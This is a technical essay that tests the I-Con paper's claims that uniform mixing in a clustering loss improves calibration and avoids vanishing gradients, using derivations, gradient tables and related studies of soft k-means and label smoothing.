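For their ImageNet experiments, Alshammari and colleagues trained a linear layer on features from a small, a base and a large DINO model. They trained for 30 epochs with Adam, using batches of 4,096 images and a learning rate that started at 0.001 and halved every ten epochs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so this is roughly 9,400 steps. They did not normalise the features, so an image with a long feature vector can reach a high confidence even if the weights are modest.

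They then added their changes one at a time and measured the Hungarian accuracy, in percent.

| | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.51 | 63.03 | 65.70 |
| With uniform mixing | 57.27 | 63.72 | 66.87 |
| With neighbour propagation as well | 58.45 | 64.87 | 67.25 |
| With a moving average as well | 57.80 | 64.75 | 67.52 |

Uniform mixing raised accuracy on the three models by 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points. These gains are modest but well above the variation reported for the debiased networks, which is less than 0.1 points. No variation is reported for the baseline. The moving average, a common way of stabilising training, lowered accuracy on two of the three models.

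The paper's headline result is much larger: Alshammari and colleagues write that a debiasing strategy they designed with their framework improves ImageNet accuracy by 8%. In their tables, however, little of this gain comes from uniform mixing. On the base model, the baseline without any mixing is already 4.4 points better than the best earlier method in their comparison, Adaloglou and colleagues' TEMI (58.62%). On the large model, for which they have no TEMI result, the baseline beats the strongest competitor, SCAN (60.15%), by more than five points. Mixing makes the difference only on the small model, where the baseline is 1.3 points behind TEMI and the debiased network is slightly ahead.

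In a separate experiment, adding nearest neighbours to the target, with no uniform share, raised the base model's accuracy from 63.03% to 64.26%, a larger gain than mixing achieved. On the large model, nearest neighbours alone made no difference, but two-step walks from neighbour to neighbour raised accuracy to 67.26%.

Alshammari and colleagues also varied the debiasing weight $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.8 and compared target-side with two-sided mixing. Some mixing helped on all three models. The best weight was usually between 0.6 and 0.8, and two-sided mixing gave the largest gains. They plotted no weights above 0.8, so the best weight could be higher. They also report that mixing helped across a range of batch sizes.

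They do not explain why two-sided mixing works better, but its effect on wrongly paired images is one possible reason. Suppose the target lists a neighbour that the network has placed firmly in another cluster, so that $q(j|i)$ is almost 0. Without mixing, the penalty $-\log q(j|i)$ has no upper limit, and the same is true of target-side mixing. With two-sided mixing, the uniform share keeps the learned probability at $\alpha/N$ or above, and the penalty can't exceed

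$$-\log\frac{\alpha}{N} = \log N + \log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The term $\log N$ is the penalty when $q$ is uniform. The penalty for a flatly contradicted neighbour is therefore only $\log(1/\alpha)$ higher, or 0.51 when $\alpha$ is 0.6. This would make a few mistaken pairs less harmful to the clusters. However, this argument is about accuracy and gives no reason to expect better probabilities.

### What the histograms show

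The evidence on confidence consists of the two histograms, one for $\alpha = 0$ and one for $\alpha = 0.4$. Alshammari and colleagues do not say which DINO model produced them or whether the images came from the training or the validation set. They also do not say which variant of mixing they used, but the histograms accompany the passage that introduces target-side mixing, so that variant is more likely.

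The weight of 0.4 is below the range they recommend. Even if the second histogram shows a well-calibrated network, a reader who follows their advice and sets $\alpha$ to 0.6 or 0.8 will get a different network.

The paper and its appendices include no ECE or reliability diagram. Either would have been easy to produce, since the researchers already had the Hungarian matching and only needed to sort the predictions by confidence. Calibration may have been a side observation, as Alshammari and colleagues do not mention it in their abstract, which the first author reused for an MIT master's thesis in May 2025.

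### The ideal confidence under target-side mixing

*I-Con* does not derive how far mixing should lower the confidence, but the calculation is short in an idealised case. In this case, $N$ images form $C$ clusters of equal size, and every listed neighbour of an image belongs to the same cluster as the image. The network gives every image the same probability $a$ for its own cluster and divides the remaining $1-a$ equally among the other clusters.

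All clusters then have the same total assignment, $N/C$, so $q(j|i)$ is again the dot product $\phi_i^\top\phi_j$ multiplied by $C/N$. If images $i$ and $j$ are in the same cluster, their dot product is

$$s = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{C-1}.$$

The first term is the probability that both images land in their own cluster, and the second is the probability that both land in the same other cluster. The cluster contains $N/C$ images, each drawn with probability $Cs/N$, so a draw starting from image $i$ stays in its cluster with probability $s$.

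Target-side mixing leaves a share of $1-\alpha$ on the listed neighbours, all of which are in the cluster. It spreads the share $\alpha$ over all images, and a fraction $1/C$ of that also falls inside the cluster. Because the network gives all images in a cluster the same probability, it can only adjust how much probability falls inside the cluster and how much outside. The divergence is smallest when these amounts agree with the target:

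$$a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{C-1} = 1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{C}.$$

Solving for $a$ gives the maximum predicted probability:

$$a = \frac{1}{C} + \left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\sqrt{1-\alpha}.$$

We can check the formula on the four images from the previous section, which form two clusters. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the target for image 1 is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), and the formula gives $a = 0.887$. The dot product is then 0.887² + 0.113² = 0.80 for two images in the same cluster and 2 × 0.887 × 0.113 = 0.20 for two images in different clusters. Dividing both by the cluster size of 2 gives 0.4 and 0.1, which match the target.

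The square root appears because the target describes a pair of images. For two images to agree with a probability of about 0.6, each needs a probability of about 0.775 for the shared cluster, since 0.775² ≈ 0.6. Label smoothing with the same weight would lower a classifier's ideal confidence further, to 0.6, because its target applies to each output separately.

For 1,000 clusters, one for each ImageNet class, the formula gives the following values.

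| Debiasing weight α | Target probability inside the image's own cluster | Ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.895 |
| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 | 0.401 | 0.633 |
| 0.8 | 0.201 | 0.448 |

Dividing the remaining probability unequally among the other classes would lower these values. Matching the target fixes the sum of the squared probabilities, so the largest probability is highest when the others are equal.

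In this ideal case, confidence does not depend on batch size or accuracy, because neither appears in the formula. The calculation uses the neighbours and the clusters but no class labels, so a network can match the target perfectly even if its clusters correspond poorly to the classes. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a network with 40% accuracy and one with 95% accuracy would both have a confidence of 0.775.

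A real network will not give every image the same confidence. A linear layer is less confident near the boundaries between its clusters, and some photographs resemble two clusters about equally. The formula gives the confidence that target-side mixing trains the network towards, and real confidences would scatter around it.

### Two-sided mixing and the return of saturation

With two-sided mixing, the loss is lowest when $q$ equals the unmixed target. In the ideal case, that target puts all its probability inside the image's own cluster, so minimizing the loss requires $s = 1$ and hence a confidence of 1 at every weight below 1. Two-sided mixing, the variant with the largest gains in accuracy, therefore has the same ideal confidence as training without mixing.

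Mixing still changes how much the network gains by approaching that point. The next table shows the divergence for one image at several confidences, assuming 1,000 clusters, a debiasing weight of 0.4 and an original target that covers the image's own cluster evenly.

| Confidence | No mixing | Target-side mixing | Two-sided mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.39 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.775 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
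| 0.900 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.026 |
| 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.90 | 0.0003 |

With target-side mixing, a confidence of 0.99 gives a higher divergence than one of 0.5, and the divergence grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. Two-sided mixing does not penalize high confidence this way, but its loss is nearly flat when confidence is high. Raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the divergence by 0.026, compared with 0.19 without mixing.

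After 30 epochs, a network trained with two-sided mixing could thus have less saturated outputs than the baseline only because training did little to push them further. If so, its confidence would depend on the learning rate and the length of training, and would tend to rise if training continued. Either variant could produce the histogram for $\alpha = 0.4$, but only target-side mixing would keep the confidence down permanently.

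Neighbours from other clusters also lower the ideal confidence, with or without mixing. Suppose only 80% of the target's probability on listed neighbours falls inside the image's own cluster and the rest is spread evenly over the other clusters. The same calculation then gives an ideal confidence of 0.894 for the baseline and for two-sided mixing, and 0.693 for target-side mixing with $\alpha = 0.4$. An unmixed target can therefore produce unsaturated outputs if the network cannot find clusters that keep neighbours together.

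This softening comes closer to measuring real uncertainty than the uniform share does, because it depends on how well the data fit the clusters. But it reflects disagreement between neighbours, which may not coincide with mistakes about the classes. For example, a tight group of photographs can have consistent neighbours and still fall into a cluster that the Hungarian matching assigns to the wrong class.

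### From lower confidence to better calibration

The argument that debiasing improves calibration holds only if the network without mixing produces saturated outputs, those outputs are overconfident, mixing lowers the confidence, and the lower confidence is closer to the accuracy.

The baseline very likely saturates. Alshammari and colleagues report this from their histogram, and it is expected in the ideal case whenever neighbours stay in the same cluster. The baseline in their experiment on neighbours seems to have used only altered copies of each image, since they added nearest neighbours as a separate step. Two copies of the same image nearly always belong in the same cluster, so this kind of target is especially likely to produce confidences near 1.

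We can infer from the accuracy figures that these outputs are overconfident, even without a reliability diagram. The ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The paper does not report the baseline's mean confidence, but if it were 0.97, the ECE would be at least 0.41 on the small model, 0.34 on the base model and 0.31 on the large one. Even if the mean were 0.85, the ECE on the large model would be at least 0.19.

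Hungarian accuracy also counts images in sensible clusters as errors, such as the indoor cats, so some of the measured overconfidence may come from a mismatch between clusters and classes. This isn't enough to support the claim about calibration, because calibration has no agreed meaning for a clustering network until someone decides which predictions count as correct. Alshammari and colleagues use Hungarian accuracy to decide this throughout their ImageNet experiments.

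Whether mixing lowers confidence depends on the variant. For target-side mixing, the calculation and the histogram both show a reduction. For two-sided mixing, any reduction in the ideal case comes from stopping training before the network reaches its optimum. The claim that mixing lowers confidence is therefore weakest for two-sided mixing, which Alshammari and colleagues found most accurate, unless the histograms show that variant and the effect survives longer training.

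There is a good argument for the last step, from lower confidence to better calibration, on ImageNet. As long as a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Lowering the confidences by 0.01 then lowers the ECE by 0.01, until one of the bins becomes underconfident. A nearly saturated network with an accuracy of 65% is far from that point, so at least some softening must improve its calibration if its predictions stay the same. Debiasing changes some predictions, but the accuracies in the experiment moved by less than two percentage points, which is too little to offset a large fall in confidence.

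The ideal case gives a rough estimate of the improvement. The table below shows the ideal confidence under target-side mixing minus each network's accuracy. It uses baseline accuracies for $\alpha = 0$ and accuracies with uniform mixing for all other weights. Positive values mean overconfidence.

| Debiasing weight α | Ideal confidence | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | +0.44 | +0.37 | +0.34 |
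| 0.4 | 0.775 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.633 | +0.06 | −0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.448 | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.22 |

In the ideal case, all images have the same confidence, so the ECE is the absolute value of each entry in the table. It is lower than the baseline's at every weight, even at 0.8, where the networks are clearly underconfident. This is the best case for the claim in *I-Con* and makes the claim plausible for ImageNet at $\alpha = 0.4$.

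It remains an estimate from an idealised model. If a real network had a mean confidence of 0.775 and an accuracy of 66.9%, its ECE could be anywhere between 0.11 and 0.56. It would be 0.11 only if no bin were underconfident, and target-side mixing makes that less likely because it draws the confidences of easy and hard images towards the same level. Suppose half of the photographs have a confidence of 0.80 and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.75 and are right 39% of the time. The easy half is underconfident by 0.15, the hard half is overconfident by 0.36, and the ECE is about 0.26. That is below the baseline's 0.34, but the improvement is much smaller than the change in mean confidence suggests.

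The loss does not show when the softening has gone too far. In an appendix, Alshammari and colleagues discuss letting a network set its own level of certainty, and they warn that a naive version could improve the loss by making every prediction less certain. A fixed uniform share in the target has a similar effect by design, because it lowers the ideal confidence equally for every image, including those the network always classifies correctly.

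Ideal confidence would equal accuracy at a weight of about 0.67 on the small model, 0.59 on the base model and 0.55 on the large one. More accurate networks need less mixing because they have less overconfidence to remove. These values lie in or near the recommended range of 0.6 to 0.8, but Alshammari and colleagues chose that range for its accuracy, based mostly on results from two-sided mixing, to which this calculation does not apply.

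On an easier task, the same weights would do harm by making the network underconfident. With ten equal classes, a fully saturated network that is right on 90% of the images has an ECE of 0.10. Target-side mixing with $\alpha = 0.4$ lowers its ideal confidence to 0.797, which replaces an overconfidence of 0.10 with an underconfidence of 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the confidence falls to 0.669 and the error rises to 0.23. A weight of about 0.21 would suit this network, but finding it takes an estimate of the network's accuracy, which normally requires labelled images.

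## Whether saturated outputs make gradients vanish

Alshammari and colleagues also claim that debiasing relieves vanishing gradients and "optimization stiffness", a term they do not define. They report no measured gradients to support this, but part of the claim can still be checked with algebra, because the gradient at the logits follows from the formula for the loss.

### Small gradients with different causes

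In a deep network, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's derivative in turn. The logistic function's slope is at most 0.25, so ten layers that each multiply the gradient by 0.25 leave less than a millionth of it. The gradient cannot have shrunk this way in the ImageNet experiments in *I-Con*, where training changed only a single linear layer on top of fixed DINO features. In that layer, the gradient for a cluster's weights is the gradient at the cluster's logit times the feature vector.

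A gradient is also small when the network has already fitted an example. If the target is (1, 0) and the output is (0.999, 0.001), the gradient should be small because little remains to correct. *Noisy Softmax* (2017) argues that outputs can saturate too early. Once an image's output saturates, the image hardly influences training any more, even though it might still have helped the network find a better solution. The paper proposes adding noise to postpone saturation.

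Saturation is harmful when an output is confidently wrong and receives almost no gradient, because training then cannot correct it. This can happen because the softmax flattens as it saturates. The rate $q(1-q)$ at which a class's probability $q$ rises with its logit is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ but only 0.001 at $q = 0.001$ or $q = 0.999$. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes a consequence for prediction sets, which list several possible classes for an input. Among inputs with a confidence above 0.99, softmax scores hardly distinguish one far from the decision boundary from one ten times further away. This is a limitation of the output, but whether the network can still learn also depends on the loss.

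### Cross-entropy and squared error

Cross-entropy cancels the flat slope of a saturated output. Its derivative with respect to the true class's probability $q$ is $-1/q$, and multiplying by $q(1-q)$, the derivative of $q$ with respect to that class's logit, leaves $-(1-q)$, which is the output minus the target. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) show that, for a single logistic neuron, the saturating derivative drops out of the cross-entropy gradient but stays in the squared-error gradient.

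For two classes, half the sum of the squared differences between output and target is $(1-q)^2$. Its gradient with respect to the true class's logit is $-2q(1-q)^2$.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy gradient | Squared-error gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −0.001 | −0.000002 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.002 |

With cross-entropy, the confidently wrong output in the last row has the largest gradient. With squared error, its gradient is less than a hundredth of an undecided output's. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds the same extra factor of $q(1-q)$ when it applies squared error to a softmax, and derives substantially longer learning times for squared error than for cross-entropy.

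The shape of the loss often shows whether a saturated output will make the gradient vanish. The squared error above can never exceed 1, so it has to level off as the output becomes more confidently wrong. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and when the output is confidently wrong, it keeps rising by about 1 for every extra unit by which the wrong class's logit exceeds the correct one's.

### The gradient for a pair of neighbours

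The clustering loss also contains a logarithm, but of a quantity that combines the outputs for two images. The following calculation starts from the formula for $q(j|i)$ in *I-Con* but does not appear in that paper. Suppose image $i$ has one listed neighbour, $j, and there are two clusters whose total assignments are equal and stay fixed. Then $q(j|i) = 2s/N$, where $s = \sum_c \phi_{ic}\phi_{jc}$ is the dot product of the two assignments, and the loss for image $i$ is $-\log s$ plus a constant.

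Applying the softmax rates from the first section to each entry of $\phi_i$ shows that the dot product changes at the rate $\phi_{ic}\phi_{jc} - \phi_{ic}s$ when the logit $z_{ic}$ rises. Dividing by $-s$ gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\log s)}{\partial z_{ic}} = \phi_{ic} - \frac{\phi_{ic}\,\phi_{jc}}{s}.$$

This is again an output minus a target, but the target is now the share of the two assignments' dot product that cluster $c$ contributes.

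Now suppose each image has probability 0.999 for one cluster and 0.001 for the other. If the neighbours are in different clusters, $s$ is 2 × 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001998, and each cluster contributes half of it. The gradient for image $i$ is 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 at the logit of its own cluster and −0.499 at the other. If both images are in the same cluster, that cluster contributes almost all of $s$, and the gradients are −0.001 and 0.001.

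Without any mixing, the loss has a large gradient on a split pair and almost none on a pair that already agrees. More saturation does not shrink the gradient on the split pair, which would still be about 0.5 if each image's less likely cluster had a probability of only one in a million.

The loss does have a flat spot, but it is at evenly split outputs rather than saturated ones. If image $j$ gives both clusters 0.5, each cluster's share of $s$ equals $\phi_{ic}$ and the gradient for image $i$ is exactly 0, whatever image $i$'s own assignment. Two images that both give 0.51 to cluster 1 have a gradient of only 0.01. A pair split between the clusters can also reach the flat spot, because each image pulls the other towards its own cluster. If both move equally fast, they meet at 0.5, where the gradient between them is 0, and which cluster they join then depends on their other neighbours.

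### What mixing changes

With target-side mixing at $\alpha = 0.4$, the listed neighbour keeps a weight of 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is spread equally over all images. Suppose the other images are as saturated as this pair, with half of them in each cluster. The half in the other cluster then has a combined weight of 0.2 and pulls image $i$ away from its own cluster with a force of 0.2 × 0.499, or about 0.1. The half in its own cluster has almost no effect.

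Two-sided mixing also changes the learned distribution, to $(1.2s + 0.4)/N$. The logarithm of this expression has the earlier gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{1.2s}{1.2s+0.4}.$$

For the split pair, this factor is 0.006, so the gradient of the neighbour's term falls from 0.499 to 0.003. Because the floor of 0.4 is much larger than $1.2s$, the loss barely changes with the distance between the two images. Weighting the term by 0.6 and adding the uniform share of the target gives a total of 0.0022.

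The table shows the full gradient at the logit of image $i$'s own cluster. A positive value means that a training step lowers this logit and with it the image's confidence.

| | Neighbour in the other cluster | Neighbour in the same cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.499 | −0.001 |
| Target-side mixing | 0.399 | 0.099 |
| Two-sided mixing | 0.0022 | −0.000005 |

Target-side mixing produces a clear gradient on saturated images that agree with their neighbours. This gradient lowers their confidence to the ideal value (0.887 for two clusters), much as label smoothing reverses the gradient on a classifier's largest logit. But it comes from the uniform share and carries no information about which images belong together. Mixing also slightly weakens the gradient on the split pair, where one is needed to correct a mistake.

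Two-sided mixing gave the largest gains in accuracy, but it creates the problem that debiasing is meant to solve. Once both images are saturated, the gradient on a split pair is less than 1/200 of its size without mixing, and it shrinks further in proportion to the smaller probability.

Two-sided mixing may increase the gradient by keeping the images from saturating, but not enough to match the gradient without it. If every image had a confidence of 0.8, the split pair would have a gradient of 0.099 with two-sided mixing, compared with 0.499 for saturated images without it.

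With 1,000 clusters, the factor becomes $600s/(600s+0.4)$, and the effect of the floor depends on how each image of a split pair distributes its remaining 0.001 of probability. If each gives all of it to the other's cluster, the factor is 0.75 and most of the pull remains. If each spreads it evenly over the other 999 clusters, the factor is 0.003 and the pull almost disappears. Real images probably fall between these cases, since a network tends to give more probability to similar classes than to unrelated ones.

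A weaker version of the claim holds for target-side mixing. When an image has a confidence of 0.999, its two logits differ by 6.9, and training has to close that gap before the image changes cluster. At a confidence of 0.887, the gap is only 2.1, so correction may take fewer steps even though the gradient is no larger. If "optimization stiffness" means that saturated images are slow to change cluster, mixing could plausibly relieve it by narrowing the gap.

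### Rounding, batches and Adam

A computer can round a small gradient to 0. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) calculates when this happens in standard code for a correctly classified image. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, it happens once the correct class's logit leads by more than about 5.5, which for two classes is a confidence of 0.996. The threshold is about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. Saturation can therefore stop learning completely, but only on examples that the network has already fitted. When the network is confidently wrong, the gradient at the true class has a magnitude near 1, so rounding does not remove it.

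Soft targets cause a different rounding error. When the output almost equals the target, standard code subtracts two nearly equal numbers. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* shows that the computed gradient then levels off at a small amount of noise instead of continuing towards 0.

The clustering loss is fairly robust to rounding on split pairs. 32-bit arithmetic stores a probability of $e^{-m}$ at full precision until the lead $m$ reaches about 87. Programmers sometimes add a small constant inside a logarithm to avoid taking the log of 0, and this would affect the loss at a smaller lead. Adding $10^{-8}$ to $s$ has the same effect as a very low floor, and the pull on a split pair starts to fade at a lead of about 19. Alshammari and colleagues report neither the number format nor any such constant.

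The calculation also held cluster sizes fixed, but they vary between real batches. In the ImageNet experiments, a batch holds only about four images per cluster, so a cluster's total assignment can easily double or halve. The loss depends on these totals, but they affect a saturated image's logits only through the factor $\phi(1-\phi)$, which is 0.001 here, so they cannot cancel a pull of 0.5. Small batches affect the uniform share more, because target-side mixing pulls an image towards whichever clusters happen to be well represented in the batch, and the direction of that pull changes from step to step.

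The Adam optimiser divides the average gradient for each weight by its recent typical size, so if every gradient became ten times smaller, the steps would stay nearly the same. But Adam can't restore the balance between examples. If split pairs contribute 200 times less than before and undecided images contribute almost as much as before, the undecided images determine how the weights change.

### Counting vanished gradients in soft k-means

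The closest published measurement concerns a soft version of k-means. Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez (2026), in *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments*, assign a point $x_i$ to $k$ centres $\mu_j$ by a softmax over negative squared distances. A temperature controls how soft the assignments are. As it approaches 0, the assignments saturate and the method becomes ordinary k-means. Their loss is

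$$F_\sigma = -2\sigma^2\sum_i\log\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-\mu_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $2\sigma^2$ is the temperature. Its gradient with respect to a point is $2\sum_j r_{ij}(x_i-\mu_j)$, with $r_{ij}$ as the assignment of point $i$ to centre $j$. The formula contains the assignments but not their derivatives, so saturation does not make it vanish. For a point at 0 with centres at −1 and 3, an assignment of (0.999, 0.001) gives a gradient of 1.992, and a completely hard assignment gives 2.

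To check this numerically, Felix Arredondo and colleagues used sixteen datasets, including artificial shapes such as circles and spirals and standard collections such as iris flowers and handwritten digits. They calculated the gradient for every point in 3,196 k-means solutions at 13 temperatures. At the lowest temperature, the derivative of the softmax fell to about $10^{-28}$, but the soft loss still had a nonzero gradient wherever ordinary k-means did. The median ratio of the two gradients' sizes was 1.000 at every temperature.

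The study shows that a saturated softmax does not always make the gradients of a clustering loss vanish, but it does not establish that training corrects saturated mistakes. The gradient in the example pulls the point towards the centre at −1, where it already belongs, and would do so even if the point belonged with the other centre. The loss also differs from the one in *I-Con*, and none of the experiments mix in a uniform distribution.

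The paper's explanation carries over more directly. Felix Arredondo and colleagues note that gradients vanish if the derivative of the loss with respect to the assignments stays bounded, as with squared error, but do not vanish with cross-entropy because its derivative is unbounded. The clustering loss without mixing behaves like cross-entropy, since the derivative of $-\log s$ is $-1/s$. Two-sided mixing replaces this derivative with $-1.2/(1.2s+0.4)$, which never exceeds 3 in size. Multiplying 3 by the softmax derivative of 0.001 gives the 0.003 found above for the split pair.

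### Other reasons why accuracy might rise

If mixing does not restore lost gradients, its gains of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points need another explanation. *Beyond I-Con* (Shone, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *I-Con* by some of the same researchers, suggests that strong gradients on split pairs may themselves be harmful. It kept the training setup from *I-Con* but replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with alternatives that have an upper limit. One alternative was the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.

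| Hungarian accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased clustering from *I-Con* | 57.8 | 64.75 | 67.52 |
| Total variation | 55.9 | 65.13 | 68.40 |

Because total variation has an upper limit, its gradient on a confidently split pair must vanish. If the target covers the neighbour's cluster evenly, the gradient in the two-cluster example is 0.001, compared with 0.499 for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Total variation still gave higher accuracy on two of the three models. The differences are small, and the debiased method also uses neighbour propagation and a moving average, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gradients. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that vanishing gradients harm the clustering.

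Shone and colleagues suspect the opposite problem, that the Kullback-Leibler divergence may cause unstable gradients. They also suggest that it penalizes separated neighbours so severely that different classes crowd together. They plotted gradient norms for a method that arranges CIFAR-10 images in a low-dimensional space, and found large spikes early in training with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They did not publish the same plot for clustering.

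Their account fits two-sided mixing well if many listed neighbours are wrong, because the floor then limits the damage from each wrong pair. It fits less well with the experiment that tested mixing alone, because few listed pairs should be wrong if the neighbours were only altered copies.

Mixing might also stop the network from committing too early to a poor grouping. Felix Arredondo and colleagues compared soft and ordinary k-means from the same starting centres. After a final round of ordinary k-means, the soft version had reached a better solution in 23.3% of runs and a worse one in 1.9%. Starting at a high temperature and lowering it slowly made the result independent of the starting centres on fifteen of the sixteen datasets. However, restarting ordinary k-means for the same computing time did about as well on nearly all the datasets.

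Softer assignments may also help by keeping more clusters in use. An unused cluster cannot match any class, so it directly lowers accuracy. In a separate experiment, Felix Arredondo and colleagues trained a network that compresses images with a codebook of 512 entries, each of which works like a cluster centre. The network used only 104 entries with hard assignments and an averaging update, but 504 with soft assignments. With soft assignments, every point pulls on every entry, including entries that are never the nearest. Alshammari and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,000 clusters their networks used with and without mixing.

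Soft assignments can also hurt accuracy. When Felix Arredondo and colleagues trained a deep network with their loss, the features contracted while the temperature stayed fixed, so the assignments kept getting softer. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% on all five datasets as the images collapsed into one or two clusters.

One could separate these explanations by recording the gradient at the logits for every listed pair during training. The decisive pairs are those that the model confidently assigns to different clusters even though they share a class, which the true labels would reveal. Training itself would not use those labels.

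| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Mixing rescues vanishing gradients | The decisive pairs have gradients near 0 without mixing and larger ones with it |
| Mixing limits the damage from wrong neighbours | Gradients shrink on pairs from different classes, and the gain disappears once those pairs are removed |
| Mixing prevents early commitment | The gain remains if $\alpha$ drops to 0 after the first ten epochs |
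| Mixing keeps clusters in use | More clusters contain images, and the gain is largest where the increase is largest |

The calculation predicts that the first row will fail and that, without mixing, gradients on the decisive pairs will be near 0.5. Testing this would take little compute because each run trains only one linear layer.

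## Softer labels and rescaled outputs in supervised classifiers

Researchers know more about softened targets in supervised classification than in clustering. They have trained classifiers with label smoothing since 2016 and can check the resulting confidences against true labels. Alshammari and colleagues call their uniform mixing analogous to label smoothing, so results for classifiers are a useful guide to what mixing may do.

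### A finite optimum for the logits

Label smoothing mixes a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes into the one-hot label. With smoothing weight $\lambda$, the target is $1-\lambda+\lambda/K$ for the true class and $\lambda/K$ for each other class. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, these values are 0.91 and 0.01.

The gradient at the logits is the output minus the target, so it is zero when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.91 and each other class 0.01. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. The true class's lead $m$ over its rivals must therefore satisfy $e^m = 0.91/0.01 = 91$, which gives $m = \ln 91$, or about 4.5. In general, the best lead is

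$$m^\star = \ln\left(1+\frac{K(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}\right).$$

For 1,000 classes and the same $\lambda$, the true class's logit lead over each other class is 9.1, although the best confidence is still only 0.90. With more classes, the true class needs a larger lead to reach the same probability.

If all rivals have equal logits, the loss under smoothing is

$$L(m) = \ln\big(1+(K-1)e^{-m}\big) + \lambda\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,m.$$

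The first term of the smoothed loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, which always falls as the lead $m$ grows. The second is a penalty proportional to the lead, equal to $0.09m$ for ten classes with $\lambda = 0.1$. Increasing the lead from 4.5 to 10 lowers the ordinary loss from 0.095 to 0.0004 but raises the smoothed loss from 0.50 to 0.90. The smoothed loss therefore reaches its minimum at a finite lead, which keeps the logits from growing without limit on separable data.

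This optimum does not depend on the network's accuracy on new images. Xia and colleagues point out that label smoothing trains the network to predict a softened version of the true class probabilities. If 60% of the photographs that look a certain way show cats, the network should report 0.6 for "cat", but its smoothed target averages 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.55. Smoothing therefore makes an otherwise perfectly calibrated network underconfident. It improves calibration only when it offsets overconfidence from another source, such as fitting the training images too closely. The value of $\lambda$ is not set to match the size of that overconfidence.

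Label smoothing has often improved calibration in practice, a finding that later researchers usually credit to *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* by Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019). But smoothing can also overcorrect. In a comparison of training losses by Mukhoti and colleagues, several of the smoothed networks had logits that were too small.

### Fewer usable predictions

Two papers had already found that calibration methods often fail to help with selective classification, in which a model sets aside inputs it is unsure about, such as a clinic's doubtful scans. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most of these methods are useless or harmful for detecting misclassified inputs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the same problem for a wider range of confidence estimation methods in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*.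 Their experiments included label smoothing at a single strength, in convolutional networks.

Xia and colleagues studied label smoothing by itself, on larger tasks. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also trained DeepLabV3+, which assigns a class to every pixel, on the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes. They changed only $\lambda$ between runs. They left out popular techniques that blend two images and their labels, because these also soften the targets.

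On ImageNet, Xia and colleagues evaluated the networks on 40,000 images and kept another 10,000 for tuning. When the networks had to answer every time, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate. As coverage fell and only the more confident predictions remained, the smoothed networks soon made more errors than the ordinary ones, and a larger $\lambda$ made this worse. When only 1% of the accepted answers could be wrong, the coverage of every smoothed network was close to zero, because even among the most confident predictions, too many were wrong for any threshold to help.

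In one Cityscapes scene, both the ordinary and the smoothed network mistook part of the pavement for road. The ordinary network ranked these pixels as uncertain, while the smoothed network ranked them among its most confident predictions. Smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tabular datasets showed the same effect, though it was weaker on the tabular data. Xia and colleagues suggest that simple data are easier to fit evenly, which would reduce the problem.

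They then added 50,889 sketches of the ImageNet classes to the 40,000 photographs. The networks, which had trained only on photographs, should fit the sketches less well. The table describes the 9,088 most confident predictions, which are 10% of the combined set.

| | Photographs accepted (error rate) | Sketches accepted (error rate) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no smoothing | 7,940 (1.2%) | 1,148 (6.4%) | 168 |
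| ResNet-50, λ = 0.1 | 7,422 (2.3%) | 1,666 (17.8%) | 470 |
| ResNet-50, λ = 0.2 | 6,808 (3.3%) | 2,280 (24.1%) | 774 |
| ResNet-50, λ = 0.3 | 6,726 (3.8%) | 2,362 (27.4%) | 905 |
| ViT, no smoothing | 8,529 (1.1%) | 559 (6.3%) | 125 |
| ViT, λ = 0.1 | 8,229 (1.9%) | 859 (11.9%) | 260 |
| ViT, λ = 0.2 | 7,927 (2.5%) | 1,161 (13.9%) | 357 |
| ViT, λ = 0.3 | 7,618 (3.3%) | 1,470 (20.0%) | 548 |

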